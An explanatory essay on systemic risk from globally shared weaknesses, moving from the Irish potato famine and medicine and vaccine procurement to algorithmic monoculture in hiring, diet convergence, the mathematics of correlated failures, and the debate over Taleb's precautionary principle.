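# Systemic risk from globally distributed monocultures

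## What a monoculture is, and what global distribution adds

A monoculture is a population of crops, products or systems similar enough to share a weakness. The word comes from farming, where it describes land planted with a single crop. A street where every front door has the same model of lock is also a monoculture, because a burglar who learns to open one lock can open them all. Members can differ in other ways, as the doors might in colour, as long as one thing can defeat every member.

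A globally distributed monoculture has members in many countries or sectors, linked by common suppliers, transport or updates. It can be a crop variety, a medicine whose active ingredient comes from a single factory, an operating system, or a general-purpose AI model (one on which many different applications are built, such as a large language model).

In a common-cause failure, one event strikes a weakness that several parts share, so they fail together without any part infecting another. For example, a power cut stops every refrigerator in a street. In contagion, failure passes from one part to the next through a link between them, as a cold spreads through a household. The two need different defences. Keeping a feverish child home from school slows the spread of a cold, but moving refrigerators apart doesn't protect them from a power cut.

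Systemic risk is the risk that a failure in one part of a system impairs the whole. It depends on how much else relies on the part that fails. A lorry that breaks down at a town's main junction during rush hour can stop traffic across the town, while the same breakdown in a lay-by mostly affects the driver. Many monocultures carry little systemic risk. If every household on a street owned the same garden hose and one frost split them all, little else would be affected.

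### The Irish potato famine

The usual example of a monoculture that carried such a risk is the Irish potato crop of the 1840s. Late blight, a disease caused by the fungus-like organism *Phytophthora infestans*, reached Ireland in the autumn of 1845. *Ireland's Great Famine*, by the economic historian Ó Gráda, reports that it destroyed about a third of that year's potatoes, nearly all of the 1846 crop and most of the 1848 one. About one million people died, an eighth of the population. That figure is an informed guess, since Ireland had no civil registration of deaths. *The Continental Famine*, a history of the same epidemic on the mainland, gives a lower figure of about 600,000.

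Irish potatoes formed a monoculture in their susceptibility to blight, even though they differed in name, taste and starch content. According to Teagasc (2020), Ireland's agricultural research agency, the main variety in 1845 was the Lumper, which growers had selected for its very high yield and which was especially susceptible to blight. Ó Gráda, in *The Lumper Potato and the Famine*, found that the Lumper was concentrated in the west, and folk memory preserved the names of many other varieties, including Cups, Minions and Thistlewhippers. Every other variety commonly sown at the time also succumbed, although popular accounts of the famine blame only the Lumper.

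A likely reason is that European growers had never needed to select for resistance to late blight. Europe had grown potatoes for three centuries without the disease, according to *The rise and fall of the Phytophthora infestans lineage*, a comparison of old and modern genomes of the pathogen. The stock was also narrow. MykoWeb's *The Intricate Story of Late Potato Blight* traces all of Europe's potatoes to a few selections from South America.

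Diet was uniform too. Roughly the poorest third of the Irish population lived almost entirely on potatoes, and a grown man ate four to five kilos a day. Ó Gráda points out that because potatoes were already the cheapest food, the poor had nothing cheaper to turn to when the crop failed.

Saville and Ristaino (2021), in *Global historic pandemics caused by the FAM-1 genotype of Phytophthora infestans*, place the pathogen's first appearance in the United States in 1843, near the ports of New York and Philadelphia. It probably crossed the Atlantic in a shipment meant to improve the health of Europe's potatoes. Belgian growers were struggling with two older diseases, curl and dry rot, which they commonly treated by bringing in seed potatoes from healthier regions. In 1844 the Belgian government planted North American stock on a farm in West Flanders. Some of the plants developed odd brown flecks,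 and some of the harvest rotted in storage. *The Continental Famine* treats this as the presumed start of the European epidemic. Gray, in *Was the Great Irish Famine a Colonial Famine?*, also attributes the blight's arrival to the international trade in seed potatoes, by way of Belgium and England.

Researchers still dispute where the pathogen first evolved. Coomber, Saville and colleagues (2025) compared 69 genomes of the pathogen and its close relatives in *A pangenome analysis reveals the center of origin and evolutionary history*, and concluded that it originated in the Andes. Other researchers argue for Mexico. Either way, the Irish case was only partly local. The potato was South American, the Lumper had come from Scotland in the 1800s, and the disease arrived through trade. Only the extreme dependence on one food was local.

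Observers noticed the blight near Courtrai in Belgium in June 1845. It crossed the Netherlands, northern France and the nearest English coast within weeks, reached western Germany, southern Denmark and eastern Ireland after the middle of August, and covered the whole of Ireland after the middle of September. The weather in 1845 was only moderately favourable to infection. The extreme susceptibility of the crop did more to make the epidemic severe. Vanhaute, Paping and Ó Gráda, in *The European subsistence crisis of 1845–1850*, assembled rough national figures for the damage:

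| | Potatoes eaten per person per day | Yield lost in 1845 | Yield lost in 1846 | Deaths in 1847 compared with earlier years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 2.1 kg | about 30% | about 88% | more than triple |
| Belgium | 0.5–0.6 kg | 87% | 43% | up 30% |
| Netherlands | 0.7 kg | 71% | 56% | up 32% |
| Prussia | 1.0–1.1 kg | no figure | 47% | up about 40% |
| France | 0.5 kg | 20% | 19% | up 4–5% |

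Crop losses alone do not explain the deaths. Belgium lost nearly its whole potato crop in 1845 and almost half the next, but had perhaps 40,000 to 50,000 excess deaths over 1846–1848, around 1% of its people. Belgians ate a quarter as many potatoes as the Irish, and their government acted early, banning food exports in September 1845 and buying grain abroad. Imports of bread grain doubled and then trebled. France also bought large quantities of Russian wheat.

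So there was food elsewhere, and some in Ireland. Irish nationalists long held that the country grew enough other food to prevent the famine and that Britain forced its export. Gray thinks later work on trade flows and calories has undermined that claim, though keeping more grain in the country and distributing it effectively might have saved many lives in the winter of 1846–47. After 1846 wheat and rye were cheap across much of Europe, but the Irish kept dying until about 1850. By then the problem was less the world's supply of food than that the Irish poor could not afford it and the British government was determined to make Ireland bear the cost of relief.

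### What global distribution changes

Against that baseline, global distribution alters four things.

Global distribution changes how many users share the weakness. About three million people in Ireland depended on potatoes as their staple, and the poor there relied on them more than anywhere else in Europe. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) observe in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* that a few staple grain species, a few companies and a few countries now dominate the world's food production. The danger also depends on how easily users could do without the product, so a small group that relies on it can be in more danger than a much larger group that doesn't. Denmark lost about half its potatoes in 1846 but suffered little hardship, because potatoes covered only 3% of its arable land.

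Global distribution also changes whether a failure can spread. Wind carried blight spores from field to field across Flanders, but over long distances the pathogen spreads mainly when people ship infected tubers, so the ocean protected Europe until the seed trade crossed it. That trade kept spreading the disease afterwards. Saville and Ristaino genotyped 137 preserved plant specimens and found the famine strain in 73% of them, on six continents. In their best reconstruction, the strain reached Africa and Asia from Europe, but this inference is weak. When they simulated data in which that route was the true one, their method identified it 53% of the time for Asia and 36% for Africa. Some failures, such as a flaw in a product's design, don't need to spread. Every copy already has the flaw when it leaves the factory, so quarantine is useless against it.

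The speed of spread also matters, because a delay gives people in places not yet affected a chance to prepare if they understand the threat. The blight took about two years to get from the American ports to Belgium and roughly three months to get from Belgium to the far side of Ireland. The first known sightings elsewhere came decades later, in India in the 1870s, Tasmania in 1907 and Kenya in 1941. In the 1840s, people did not understand the threat. American reports from 1843 to 1845 put crop losses at between 33% and 50%, according to The Microbiologist, but their writers disagreed about whether the fungus caused the rot or followed it. A modern software update can reach its users within hours, which leaves no comparable time to prepare, even if the science is good.

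Last, global distribution affects whether anyone unaffected can supply a substitute, meaning something different that can do the same job when the usual supply fails. Belgium and France could buy grain in 1846 because other places still had some to sell. A weakness that every producer shares removes that option. The substitute can also fail for reasons of its own. In 1846 the Netherlands, Belgium and Prussia lost 40–50% of their rye, the main bread grain of the poor, to drought, field mice, hail and a fungal disease of rye, all unrelated to the potato blight. Vanhaute and colleagues judge that a grain failure alone rarely produced a subsistence crisis, and that losing grain and potatoes in the same place was lethal. Even an unaffected supplier has to be willing to sell. Sweden, which suffered comparatively little, banned potato exports in 1846 and grain exports in August 1847.

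The four do not always change together. Faster shipping, for instance, speeds up the spread of a disease but also the delivery of its remedy, and a supplier with customers on every continent may also have a spare factory on a different continent from its main one. Each case needs checking on all four counts before anyone calls it a systemic risk.

### Protection and exposure

The argument that trade protects against scarcity is old. Ó Gráda (2018), in *The Next World and the New World*, quotes the Qianlong emperor of China as observing in 1742 that "if the harvest is poor in one place, it may be good in another". Merchants would carry grain to the place with the poor harvest, and prices would fall. Adam Smith later made the stronger claim that smoothly working markets could cope even with major crop failures, and his version became influential in Europe.

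Ireland's later history fits the emperor's point fairly well. Blight caused further serious potato failures in the early 1860s and the late 1870s, which brought privation to the west but no significant rise in deaths. *The Irish grain trade from the Famine to the First World War* (Brunt and Cannon, 2004) shows that, in between, imports of wheat and maize grew massively and wheat consumption per person was on its way to tripling. Trade does not fully explain why deaths did not rise, since the population was much smaller after the famine and the survivors were better off. People with no money also cannot buy food from a good harvest elsewhere, and Ó Gráda finds that markets often functioned more or less normally during famines without doing much to relieve them.

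The emperor's reasoning depends on the word "may". It holds when harvests in different places fail for different reasons. A region that buys food from ten countries is protected against its own drought and against a drought in any one of the ten. But if all ten grow the same susceptible variety, or plant seed from the same breeder, the region has also taken on a risk it did not face when it grew its own food. How much protection remains depends on how strongly the suppliers' failures are correlated.

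Arnscheidt and colleagues describe the same trade-off for connected systems in general. Links make small shocks less harmful by letting resources flow to local shortfalls, but they make large shocks worse by letting failures cascade. In a thought experiment they borrow, a hundred ladders are leaned against a wall and tied together. Each ladder is now much less likely to fall, but if any do, they all will. The rope represents the links through which contagion spreads. A shared weakness can cause many failures at once without such links, since a hundred untied ladders on the same wet lawn can all slip in one storm.

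This makes it hard to judge from experience whether the benefit outweighs the harm. The benefit appears in every ordinary bad year that passes without a shortage, while the harm is rare and comes all at once. Thirty good years of trading are strong evidence that the arrangement handles local failures, but almost no evidence of how it would handle a shared one. Belgium's growers had been renewing their seed from abroad since about 1800, with good results, before the shipment that seems to have brought the blight.

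Research on such links developed in stages. Definitions of systemic risk from the early 2000s distinguished the failure of an entire system from the failure of some of its components. Later work examined how small disruptions grow into large ones, and from the early 2010s several groups studied this process at a global scale. An influential 2015 account attributed global crises to three trends: the growing scale of human activity, denser connections and declining diversity. Arnscheidt and colleagues have since connected this research to the study of global catastrophes, using the death of a tenth of humanity as a rough threshold.

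*Global Systemic Stresses* (Lawrence, Shipman and Collins, 2025) separates sameness from connectedness, which much of this writing treats as one problem. It lists three sources of weakness with different remedies. Variety helps with homogenization, in which the parts come to resemble one another. Firebreaks help with hyper-connection, in which the links outgrow what the parts can handle. Concentration, in which too much runs through a few hubs, calls for spreading the load over more hubs. Real cases tend to mix the three. In the financial crisis of 2007–2009, banks were densely connected and also held similar instruments, so it is difficult to say how much damage either condition would have done alone.

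## How purchasing leads distant buyers to the same supplier

Procurement, the process of choosing and contracting with suppliers, can produce a monoculture that nobody intended. Each buyer looks for the best offer, and buyers on different continents who compare the same sellers by similar rules tend to choose the same one.

### Why buyers converge

Volume discounts are one reason distant buyers choose the same supplier. Suppose a factory costs £1 million a year to run, however much it makes, and each tablet needs 10p of ingredients. If the factory makes ten million tablets a year, they cost 20p each. If two such factories split the order equally, each tablet costs 30p. Buyers therefore save by pooling their orders with one factory. *The impact of pharmaceutical tendering on prices and market concentration* (Wouters, Sandberg and colleagues) cites a comparison across 37 low- and middle-income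 countries. Generic medicines bought in bulk for international charities cost 34% less, on average, than the same products in local pharmacies, though the pharmacies' own costs probably explain part of the gap.

Large buyers often choose suppliers by tender, in which sellers submit confidential bids and the buyer scores them by a set rule. South Africa's government has bought medicines for its public hospitals and clinics this way since 1982. In most cases the lowest price earns 90 of the 100 points, and the other ten depend on how much of the firm's ownership and management comes from groups that apartheid disadvantaged. Bids earn no points for using a factory that nobody else relies on, although the government sometimes splits a contract to guard against shortages.

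Prices under the tenders fell by about 40% or more in most categories between 2003 and 2016, and by 70% for cancer drugs. Over the same years, the number of firms winning contracts fell from 49 to 32 for tablets and other solid medicines, and from 25 to 13 for cancer drugs. Some of that decline may have occurred because the government was also buying fewer different products. Most of the markets stayed reasonably competitive, but the market for contraceptives did not. Wouters and colleagues suggest this is because the risk of contamination prevents a contraceptive factory from making much else, so a firm that loses the tender often has to close its plant, which leaves fewer bidders for the next tender.

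Certification limits which suppliers international buyers can choose from before they compare prices. The World Health Organization (WHO) vets vaccines for these buyers, which saves each country from having to check them itself. Vietnam, China and Bangladesh have all made cholera vaccines for their own use, but the agencies that supply the global emergency stockpile can buy only WHO-approved vaccines. According to Devex's *Cholera prevention campaigns resume after years of vaccine scarcity*, the stockpile long relied on two manufacturers, Shantha Biotechnics in India and EuBiologics in South Korea. Shantha stopped production in 2022, leaving only EuBiologics. Gavi's *What is the cholera vaccine stockpile?* describes how the stockpile was kept in a single warehouse outside Seoul that belonged to EuBiologics. The vaccine's low price also contributed to the reliance on so few suppliers, because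 it gave firms little reason to make it. BioSpectrum India reports that Shantha's vaccine is back in production and that its WHO approval has been transferred to the new owner.

Buyers also want products that work with what others already have. In the 1840s the Great Western Railway's rails were about seven feet apart, while most other British lines used 4 feet 8½ inches. At Gloucester, where the two met, porters had to carry goods from one train to another. A new railway therefore did best to use the same width as its neighbours, even if the other width made for better trains. Parliament required the narrower width for most new lines in 1846, and the Great Western converted the last of its wide track in 1892.

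Once a buyer has a supplier, the time and money needed to switch discourage it from looking for another. A South African medicine maker adding a new source for an active ingredient may have to wait two years for the regulator's approval. Its tender contracts last only two or three years, so if it loses its source midway, it may be unable to replace it before the contract ends. It could apply for approval of a second source in advance, but that costs money and brings little benefit unless the first source fails.

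### A model in which the better product leaves everyone worse off

The buyers discussed so far lose from sharing a supplier only if that supplier fails. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that buyers can lose from sharing a supplier even when it works without failure.

In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value, which is the same to both firms but which neither can see. A firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or use a ranking from an algorithm. The two firms' staffs make independent mistakes. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, including the same mistakes. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest candidate on its list still available.

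Suppose there are three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0. Mistakes follow the Mallows model, a standard description of ranking errors that Kleinberg and Raghavan use. In it, the probability of a ranking is proportional to φ^(−d), where d is the number of pairs of candidates in the wrong order and φ measures accuracy. Let φ be 2 for each firm's staff and 2.2 for the algorithm. The staff then put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires:

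| | Other firm uses its own staff | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own staff | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 64.1 | 61.9 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whether or not the other firm uses it. If the other firm doesn't, using it raises the firm's result from 62.1 to 64.1, and if the other firm does, from 61.4 to 61.9. So both use it, and each gets 61.9, slightly less than the 62.1 each had when neither did.

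The algorithm raises the average value of the first person hired from 71.4 to 73.9, but lowers that of the second from 52.7 to 50. When the firms share a list, the second firm hires the next candidate on it, even if the ranking is wrong. If it ranks the remaining candidates itself, it may spot someone good whom the first firm underrated. The chance that neither firm hires the best candidate is 11.6% with separate lists and 12.4% with a shared one.

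In this example, sharing the algorithm leaves both firms worse off, with neither gaining by dropping it alone, only if it puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, a firm whose rival used the algorithm would do better to rely on its own staff. Above it, sharing the algorithm makes both firms better off than they were before. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are small. With three firms and four candidates, the average hire was worth 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. In another example, the loss was about 4%.

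Their general result is that, however accurate the staff are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt to their cost. It needs two conditions:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first name on either list must be better, on average, than the second name on the same list. This makes a fresh look worth more than reading further down the old list.
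- The firm that hires second must do better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking, and so was less likely to have taken the best person.

Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, but not in every plausible model of error. In the well-known Plackett–Luce model, sharing a ranking makes no difference and each firm should use the most accurate one. Kleinberg and Raghavan also found a case with 15 candidates in which the second firm did better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own.

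A later paper, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026), proves that when each firm chooses its own source of advice, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the best achievable total, for any number of firms and sources. The proof compares the actual hires with those in the best arrangement. If at least half the value in the best arrangement lies in people whom an earlier firm has already hired, the actual total includes them and is at least half the best. Otherwise, more than half the value lies in people who are still free when the firm's turn comes. The amounts each firm could expect if it switched, on its own, to the source it would use in the best arrangement add up to at least that much. No firm gains by switching, so the actual total must be at least as high.

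That guarantee requires that no candidate is worth less than zero and that every source is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If sources don't meet the second requirement, the guarantee weakens gradually as their bias grows, and the possible loss has no upper limit if the bias can be arbitrarily strong. Half is also a low minimum, and some constructed cases come close to it.

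Raghavan has since become less worried about the problem. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that a single true ranking of candidates is an idealisation. They also suggest that a vendor could combine many algorithms into one. Firms sharing the combined algorithm could do at least as well as firms using the separate ones, though it is unclear whether anyone could build it.

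The model covers purchases in which the second firm does worse because it uses the same list as the first and must choose from what the first left behind. Two hospitals that buy the same tablets do not harm each other's patients in this way, but both are at risk if the tablets stop coming or turn out to be faulty.

### More variety in each country, less between countries

Food supplies show convergence on a much larger scale. *Increasing homogeneity in global food supplies and the implications for food security* (Khoury, Bjorkman and colleagues, 2014) draws on United Nations figures for the food available per person from 1961 to 2009 in 152 countries, home to 98% of the world's people. The figures cover 52 crop commodities, some single crops and others groups such as "other vegetables".

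The typical country began eating more kinds of crop and depending less on its largest one. Southeast Asia, for instance, became less reliant on rice. But countries' diets became 35.7% more similar to one another on average, and 16.7% more similar to the world average diet. Khoury and colleagues also plotted the countries on a two-dimensional map, with similar diets close together. Between 1961 and 2009, the circle they used to measure variation between countries lost 68.8% of its area. Its diameter shrank less, by about 44%.

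Diets in different countries can become more varied and more alike at the same time. Suppose one country gets 90% of its calories from rice and 10% from yams, while another gets 80% from millet and 20% from sorghum, so their diets have no crops in common. Fifty years later, the first gets 50% from rice, 30% from wheat and 20% from soybean oil, and the second gets 30% from rice, 40% from wheat and 30% from soybean oil. Each country now eats three crops instead of two, so shoppers in both see more choice. But the two diets now overlap by 80%, and the number of crops eaten across both countries has fallen from four to three.

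None of the 52 commodities disappeared, and all but cottonseed oil reached more countries. Wheat, rice, soybean and palm oil became more important, while millet, sorghum, yams and cassava became less so. Minor local crops may have declined further, but the figures group many of them together or omit them.

Khoury and colleagues attribute the convergence to rising incomes, freer trade, supermarkets, and breeding programmes and subsidies that favour a few major crops, but they did not measure how much each contributed. *Global relationships between crop diversity and nutritional stability* found that imports supplied most of Europe's gain in crop diversity after 1961.

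Similar diets do not necessarily mean a monoculture, because two countries can eat different varieties of wheat with different weaknesses. The figures cover crop species, not varieties, so they would not have distinguished the Lumper from any other Irish potato, though in that case the distinction turned out not to matter.

Newer data suggest that what countries grow has converged less than what they eat. Mariani, Cadotte and colleagues (2021), in *National-scale changes in crop diversity through the Anthropocene*, studied what countries grew between 1961 and 2017. Nearly all of them added crops, mostly in the 1980s and 1990s, but their crop mixes became only modestly more alike. Trade can explain the difference. If one country grows only wheat, another grows only soybeans, and they exchange half their harvests, they will have the same diet despite growing different crops.

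Diets may not be converging everywhere. *High-income countries dietary trajectories diverge from the global nutrition transition* (Giordano, Tuninetti and Laio, 2026) examined 188 countries from 1970 to 2021. As countries grew richer, they generally got more of their calories from animal products and less from cereals, but Canada, Norway, the UK and several other rich countries have been moving the other way. A study of food spending in more than 90 countries, summarised by the food-research platform TABLE, also found that poorer countries' habits do not always move towards those of richer ones. Neither study tracks individual crops, so neither shows whether the trend Khoury and colleagues measured has continued.

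### Hidden shared suppliers

A careful buyer can use two suppliers and still depend on a single hidden shared supplier, which is a firm or component that several apparently separate suppliers rely on.

Suppose ten hospitals each buy the same medicine from two of five suppliers, and no two hospitals use the same pair. Each supplier has a 1 in 10 chance of halting deliveries during a given winter, for reasons of its own such as a fire or a strike. Each hospital then has a 1 in 100 chance of losing both its suppliers. The chance that all ten hospitals lose both is 1 in 100,000, since all five suppliers would have to halt.

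But all five suppliers buy their active ingredient from the same plant, which has a 5% chance of shutting down that winter. If it does, and nobody has enough stock to cover the gap, all five stop. Each hospital's chance of losing both its suppliers is really about 6%, and the chance that all ten hospitals lose both is about 5%.

No hospital could learn from its own files that the five suppliers all buy their ingredient from the same plant. South African tender contracts, for example, record the price, the expected quantity and the winning manufacturer, but the manufacturer buys its own supplies separately. If the ten hospitals pooled their contracts, they would find the names of five suppliers but not the plant. Each supplier knows where it buys its ingredient, but not necessarily where its competitors buy theirs. Delivery records do not reveal the shared plant either, because the suppliers'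 interruptions are unrelated as long as the plant keeps running. An organisation that buys AI tools from two vendors can likewise be unaware that both tools run on one model.

Even counting suppliers takes some research. Wouters and colleagues had to trace mergers and ownership before they could measure competition, and they counted Sandoz and Novartis as one firm because Novartis then owned Sandoz. Ownership records would not have shown them whether separate firms relied on the same ingredient plant. Medicine regulators are better placed to find this out because manufacturers must register the sources of their active ingredients.

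## Why shared weaknesses do not average out

Take 100 farming regions, each with a 1% chance of losing its harvest in a given year. On average, one region fails a year. If the regions fail independently, at least one fails in 63% of years, but the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is about 8 in 100 million. Now suppose all 100 plant the same variety, and either all fail or none does. The average is still one failure a year, but the chance that ten or more fail in the same year rises to 1 in 100.

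Most of the time, the uniform regions also have the better record. They have a 74% chance of going thirty years without losing a harvest, while the independent regions have practically no chance.

### How much protection is left

Most real groups of suppliers or regions fall somewhere between these extremes. Variance, the average squared distance of a result from its mean, gives a way to measure where. Suppose each of N parts has variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ. In the variance of their total, each part contributes σ², and each of the N(N−1) ordered pairs contributes ρσ². Taking the average instead of the total divides the variance by N²:

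Variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N−1)ρσ²] / N² = (1−ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second does not contain N, so adding parts never reduces it. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) use the same formula for trading programs built on large language models, whose errors they found to be correlated.

*Effective Sample Size* (2014), a post on a mathematics blog, defines the effective number as the number of independent draws that would give the same precision as the correlated ones. The average of n independent parts has variance σ²/n, and setting that equal to the formula above gives n = N/(1+(N−1)ρ). With 100 parts and a correlation of 0.1, n is 100/10.9, or about nine.

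| Number of parts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

The effective number of parts cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many parts there are. At a correlation of 0.1, a buyer who goes from 100 suppliers to 1,000 gains less than one effective supplier. Keeping the 100 suppliers and cutting the correlation to 0.01 would add about 41.

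Correlation can also be negative, as when the rain that ruins one region's harvest helps another's. The average then varies less than it would if the regions were independent. But three or more regions cannot all be exact opposites of one another. The worked solution *Ex. 15.1* gives −1/(N−1) as the lowest correlation that every pair among N regions can share, since anything lower would make the variance of the average negative. For 100 regions, that is about −0.01.

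The effective number does not measure how bad the worst year can be. Suppose one set of 100 regions is exposed to a disease that arrives about once in 1,000 years and destroys every harvest. A second set of 100 has terrible weather about once in 37 years, and each region then has a one in five chance of failing. If ordinary failures bring each region's total to 1% of years, the correlation between regions is 0.1 in both sets, and each set is worth about nine independent regions. But the disease destroys all 100 harvests when it arrives, while the terrible weather destroys about 20 at a time and practically never all 100.

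### Calm years and crises

In the disease example, a fifty-year record has a 95% chance of not including the disease. The regions fail independently in years without it, so an analyst using a record without the disease would probably estimate a correlation near zero, when the true value is 0.1.

A crisis can also create new correlation, because people react to it in the same way. If one country bans grain exports, its neighbours may do the same to protect their own supplies. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) gives the 2008 financial crash as an example. Financial firms had become more dependent on one another, but the danger did not show in the data since the 1980s, which looked so stable that economists named the period the "great moderation".

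Ross and colleagues produced a similar reversal in a simulated market, where the similarity of AI traders stopped being useful once their information was bad. When the traders read ordinary market commentary, every order pushed the price towards the asset's true value. The researchers then gave all the traders comments claiming that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high, and only 42–68% of orders, depending on the model, pushed the price the right way. With no other kind of trader in the market, prices strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as they did with traders who bought and sold at random.

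### A part's own failures and shared ones

Reliability engineers often can't wait for a crisis to reveal how equipment failures are correlated, so they divide each part's failures into those with a cause specific to that part and those with a cause shared by other parts.

Suppose two suppliers each fail 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail at once 0.01% of the time. If a fifth of each supplier's failures are shared, a common cause stops both 0.2% of the time, and each fails separately another 0.8%. The chance that both fail at once is then about 0.2% + (0.8% × 0.8%), or 0.206%, roughly twenty times the independent figure.

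Adding a third supplier exposed to the same common cause would only reduce the chance of losing all of them from 0.206% to 0.200%, whereas it would reduce the chance a hundredfold if the suppliers were independent. Almost all of the risk comes from the shared cause, so halving the shared failures would nearly halve the risk, while reducing each supplier's own separate failures would hardly help.

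Nuclear engineers have measured the fraction of failures that are shared for some equipment. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a database of failures at US nuclear power plants to estimate that, for a pair of motor-driven pumps, about 1.1% of failures to start involve both pumps. The figure is 3.5% for environmental causes (such as debris or extreme temperatures), 1.9% for human error, and 1.5% for faults in design, manufacture or installation.

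Even these small fractions matter. If 1.1% of failure events involve both pumps, about 2% of each pump's failures are shared. Two suppliers that each failed 1% of the time, with 2% of those failures shared, would fail together about 0.03% of the time, three times as often as if their failures were independent.

Shared failures in the plants fell from 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017–2020. That is good for safety, but Ma and colleagues warn that it leaves too few events to estimate the fractions well. The problem is worse for a worldwide monoculture because there is only one world wheat crop to observe, whereas engineers can pool records from many similar pumps.

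### When harm grows faster than the number of failures

The independent and uniform regions would suffer the same average harm if ten failures did exactly ten times the harm of one. But small losses are often easier to cover than large ones. Suppose the 100 regions keep a common reserve that can replace five lost harvests. With independent regions, the reserve runs short about once in 1,900 years, usually by one harvest, while with uniform regions it runs short once in 100 years, by 95 harvests. The average number of unreplaced harvests is about 1,500 times higher with uniform regions than with independent ones.

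Taleb and colleagues argue that anything fragile that has lasted must be harmed disproportionately more by large shocks than by small ones. Seismologists record millions of earthquakes a year, and if each one damaged a coffee cup in proportion to the earthquake's size, the cup would soon break. It survives because small tremors don't damage it, though one large earthquake could destroy it.

Shared weaknesses are safer when a single failure is enough to cause all the harm. A factory that needs an ingredient from each of 100 regions, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year, would have to stop in 63% of years if the regions failed independently, but in only 1% if they all failed together.

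### The argument from ruin

Nassim Nicholas Taleb and colleagues take the point about large failures much further by distinguishing harm that stays local from harm that spreads. Independent local harms average out, much as people's weights do. Nobody weighs as much as ten average adults, so no one person can dominate the total. When harms depend on one another, the total can behave more like wealth, where one person can own more than the poorest two billion. Connections between harms make this possible but not certain, since correlation may only widen the ordinary swings in the total.

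Harm that spreads can end in ruin, by which they mean a loss with no recovery, such as extinction. A gambler who loses everything cannot win it back, because he has nothing left to bet. Small risks of ruin also add up. A 1 in 10,000 chance seems reasonable once, but after 10,000 such chances the probability of ruin is 63%, and it keeps approaching certainty. (This assumes that the risk does not shrink with experience. If each chance were half the one before, the total would never exceed 2 in 10,000.)

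They then measure harm as the amount destroyed multiplied by how long the destruction lasts. Ruin is permanent, so they treat its harm as infinite. Any chance of infinite harm, however small, outweighs every finite benefit, which makes ordinary cost-benefit analysis useless. Their version of the precautionary principle therefore requires anyone proposing an action that might cause ruin to show with near-certainty that it is safe. They think analysts can tell where the principle applies by asking whether harm could spread through the system, even if nobody knows what the harm would be.

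A small amount of nuclear power passes this test because an accident would do local damage that people can estimate. Genetically modified crops fail it because they can cross with wild plants, after which nobody could separate the two. In 2014 they made up almost 90% of US maize, which goes into many processed foods. According to Taleb and colleagues, traditional breeding changes crops slowly enough for harmful variants to die out locally. Genetic engineering combined with monoculture can spread an untested change everywhere before anyone notices a fault.

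The statistician Gelman (2015) is broadly sympathetic and agrees that highly correlated risks, such as asteroid impacts and world wars, need different treatment from largely separate ones, such as car crashes. But he is sceptical of arguments about the burden of proof, which he thinks are like considering only one side of a bet.

### Does ruin have an infinite cost?

Novella (2014), in *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs*, tests the idea of infinite harm by imagining an experiment that could give the world cheap, clean fusion power but has a one in a trillion chance of creating a black hole that swallows the Earth. He would run it, partly because fusion would reduce other dangers, such as climate change. He agrees that society should tolerate almost no risk of extinction, but he doesn't accept that every permanent harm is infinite, since a permanent harm can be small.

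A reader commenting on Gelman's post made a more basic objection. If each person can get only a finite amount of good from life, and only finitely many people will ever live, then the future good that extinction would prevent is finite, however enormous.

Even if the loss from ruin were infinite, that would not settle whether to ban modified crops, because a ban might also carry some tiny chance of ruin, for example if a disease wiped out a staple that engineers could have made resistant. Both choices would then have an infinite expected loss, and the calculation could not rank them. Taleb and colleagues dismiss the argument that modified crops are needed to prevent famine, comparing it to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They blame hunger on bad policy, and point out that the maize the United States turns into ethanol could feed two-thirds of a billion people. That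 is a serious reply about hunger today, but it doesn't help us choose between two small chances of ruin.

Some philosophers avoid using infinite values by giving catastrophe absolute priority. Their rule selects whichever option makes catastrophe least likely and considers other benefits only to break ties. This can rank two risky choices, but *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* (Stefánsson, 2024) shows that it gives strange results when harm comes in degrees. Suppose a government deciding whether to lock down counts 1,000 patients in intensive care as a catastrophe. If its experts expect at most 999, a large enough economic gain can justify staying open. If the least trustworthy expert then predicts 1,000, no gain can justify it, even though the difference is one patient.

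Making the threshold vague does not solve the problem. If one extra patient never turns an acceptable outcome into a catastrophe, the government can accept a little more money for each extra patient until it reaches an outcome it would reject in favour of the one it started with, so its choices form a cycle. Avoiding both problems can leave it with no permissible choice. Stefánsson allows that extinction may be different in kind from near-extinction, which would make the rule fit that case better. Stefánsson also allows that even a flawed rule may work well in practice when probabilities are hard to estimate.

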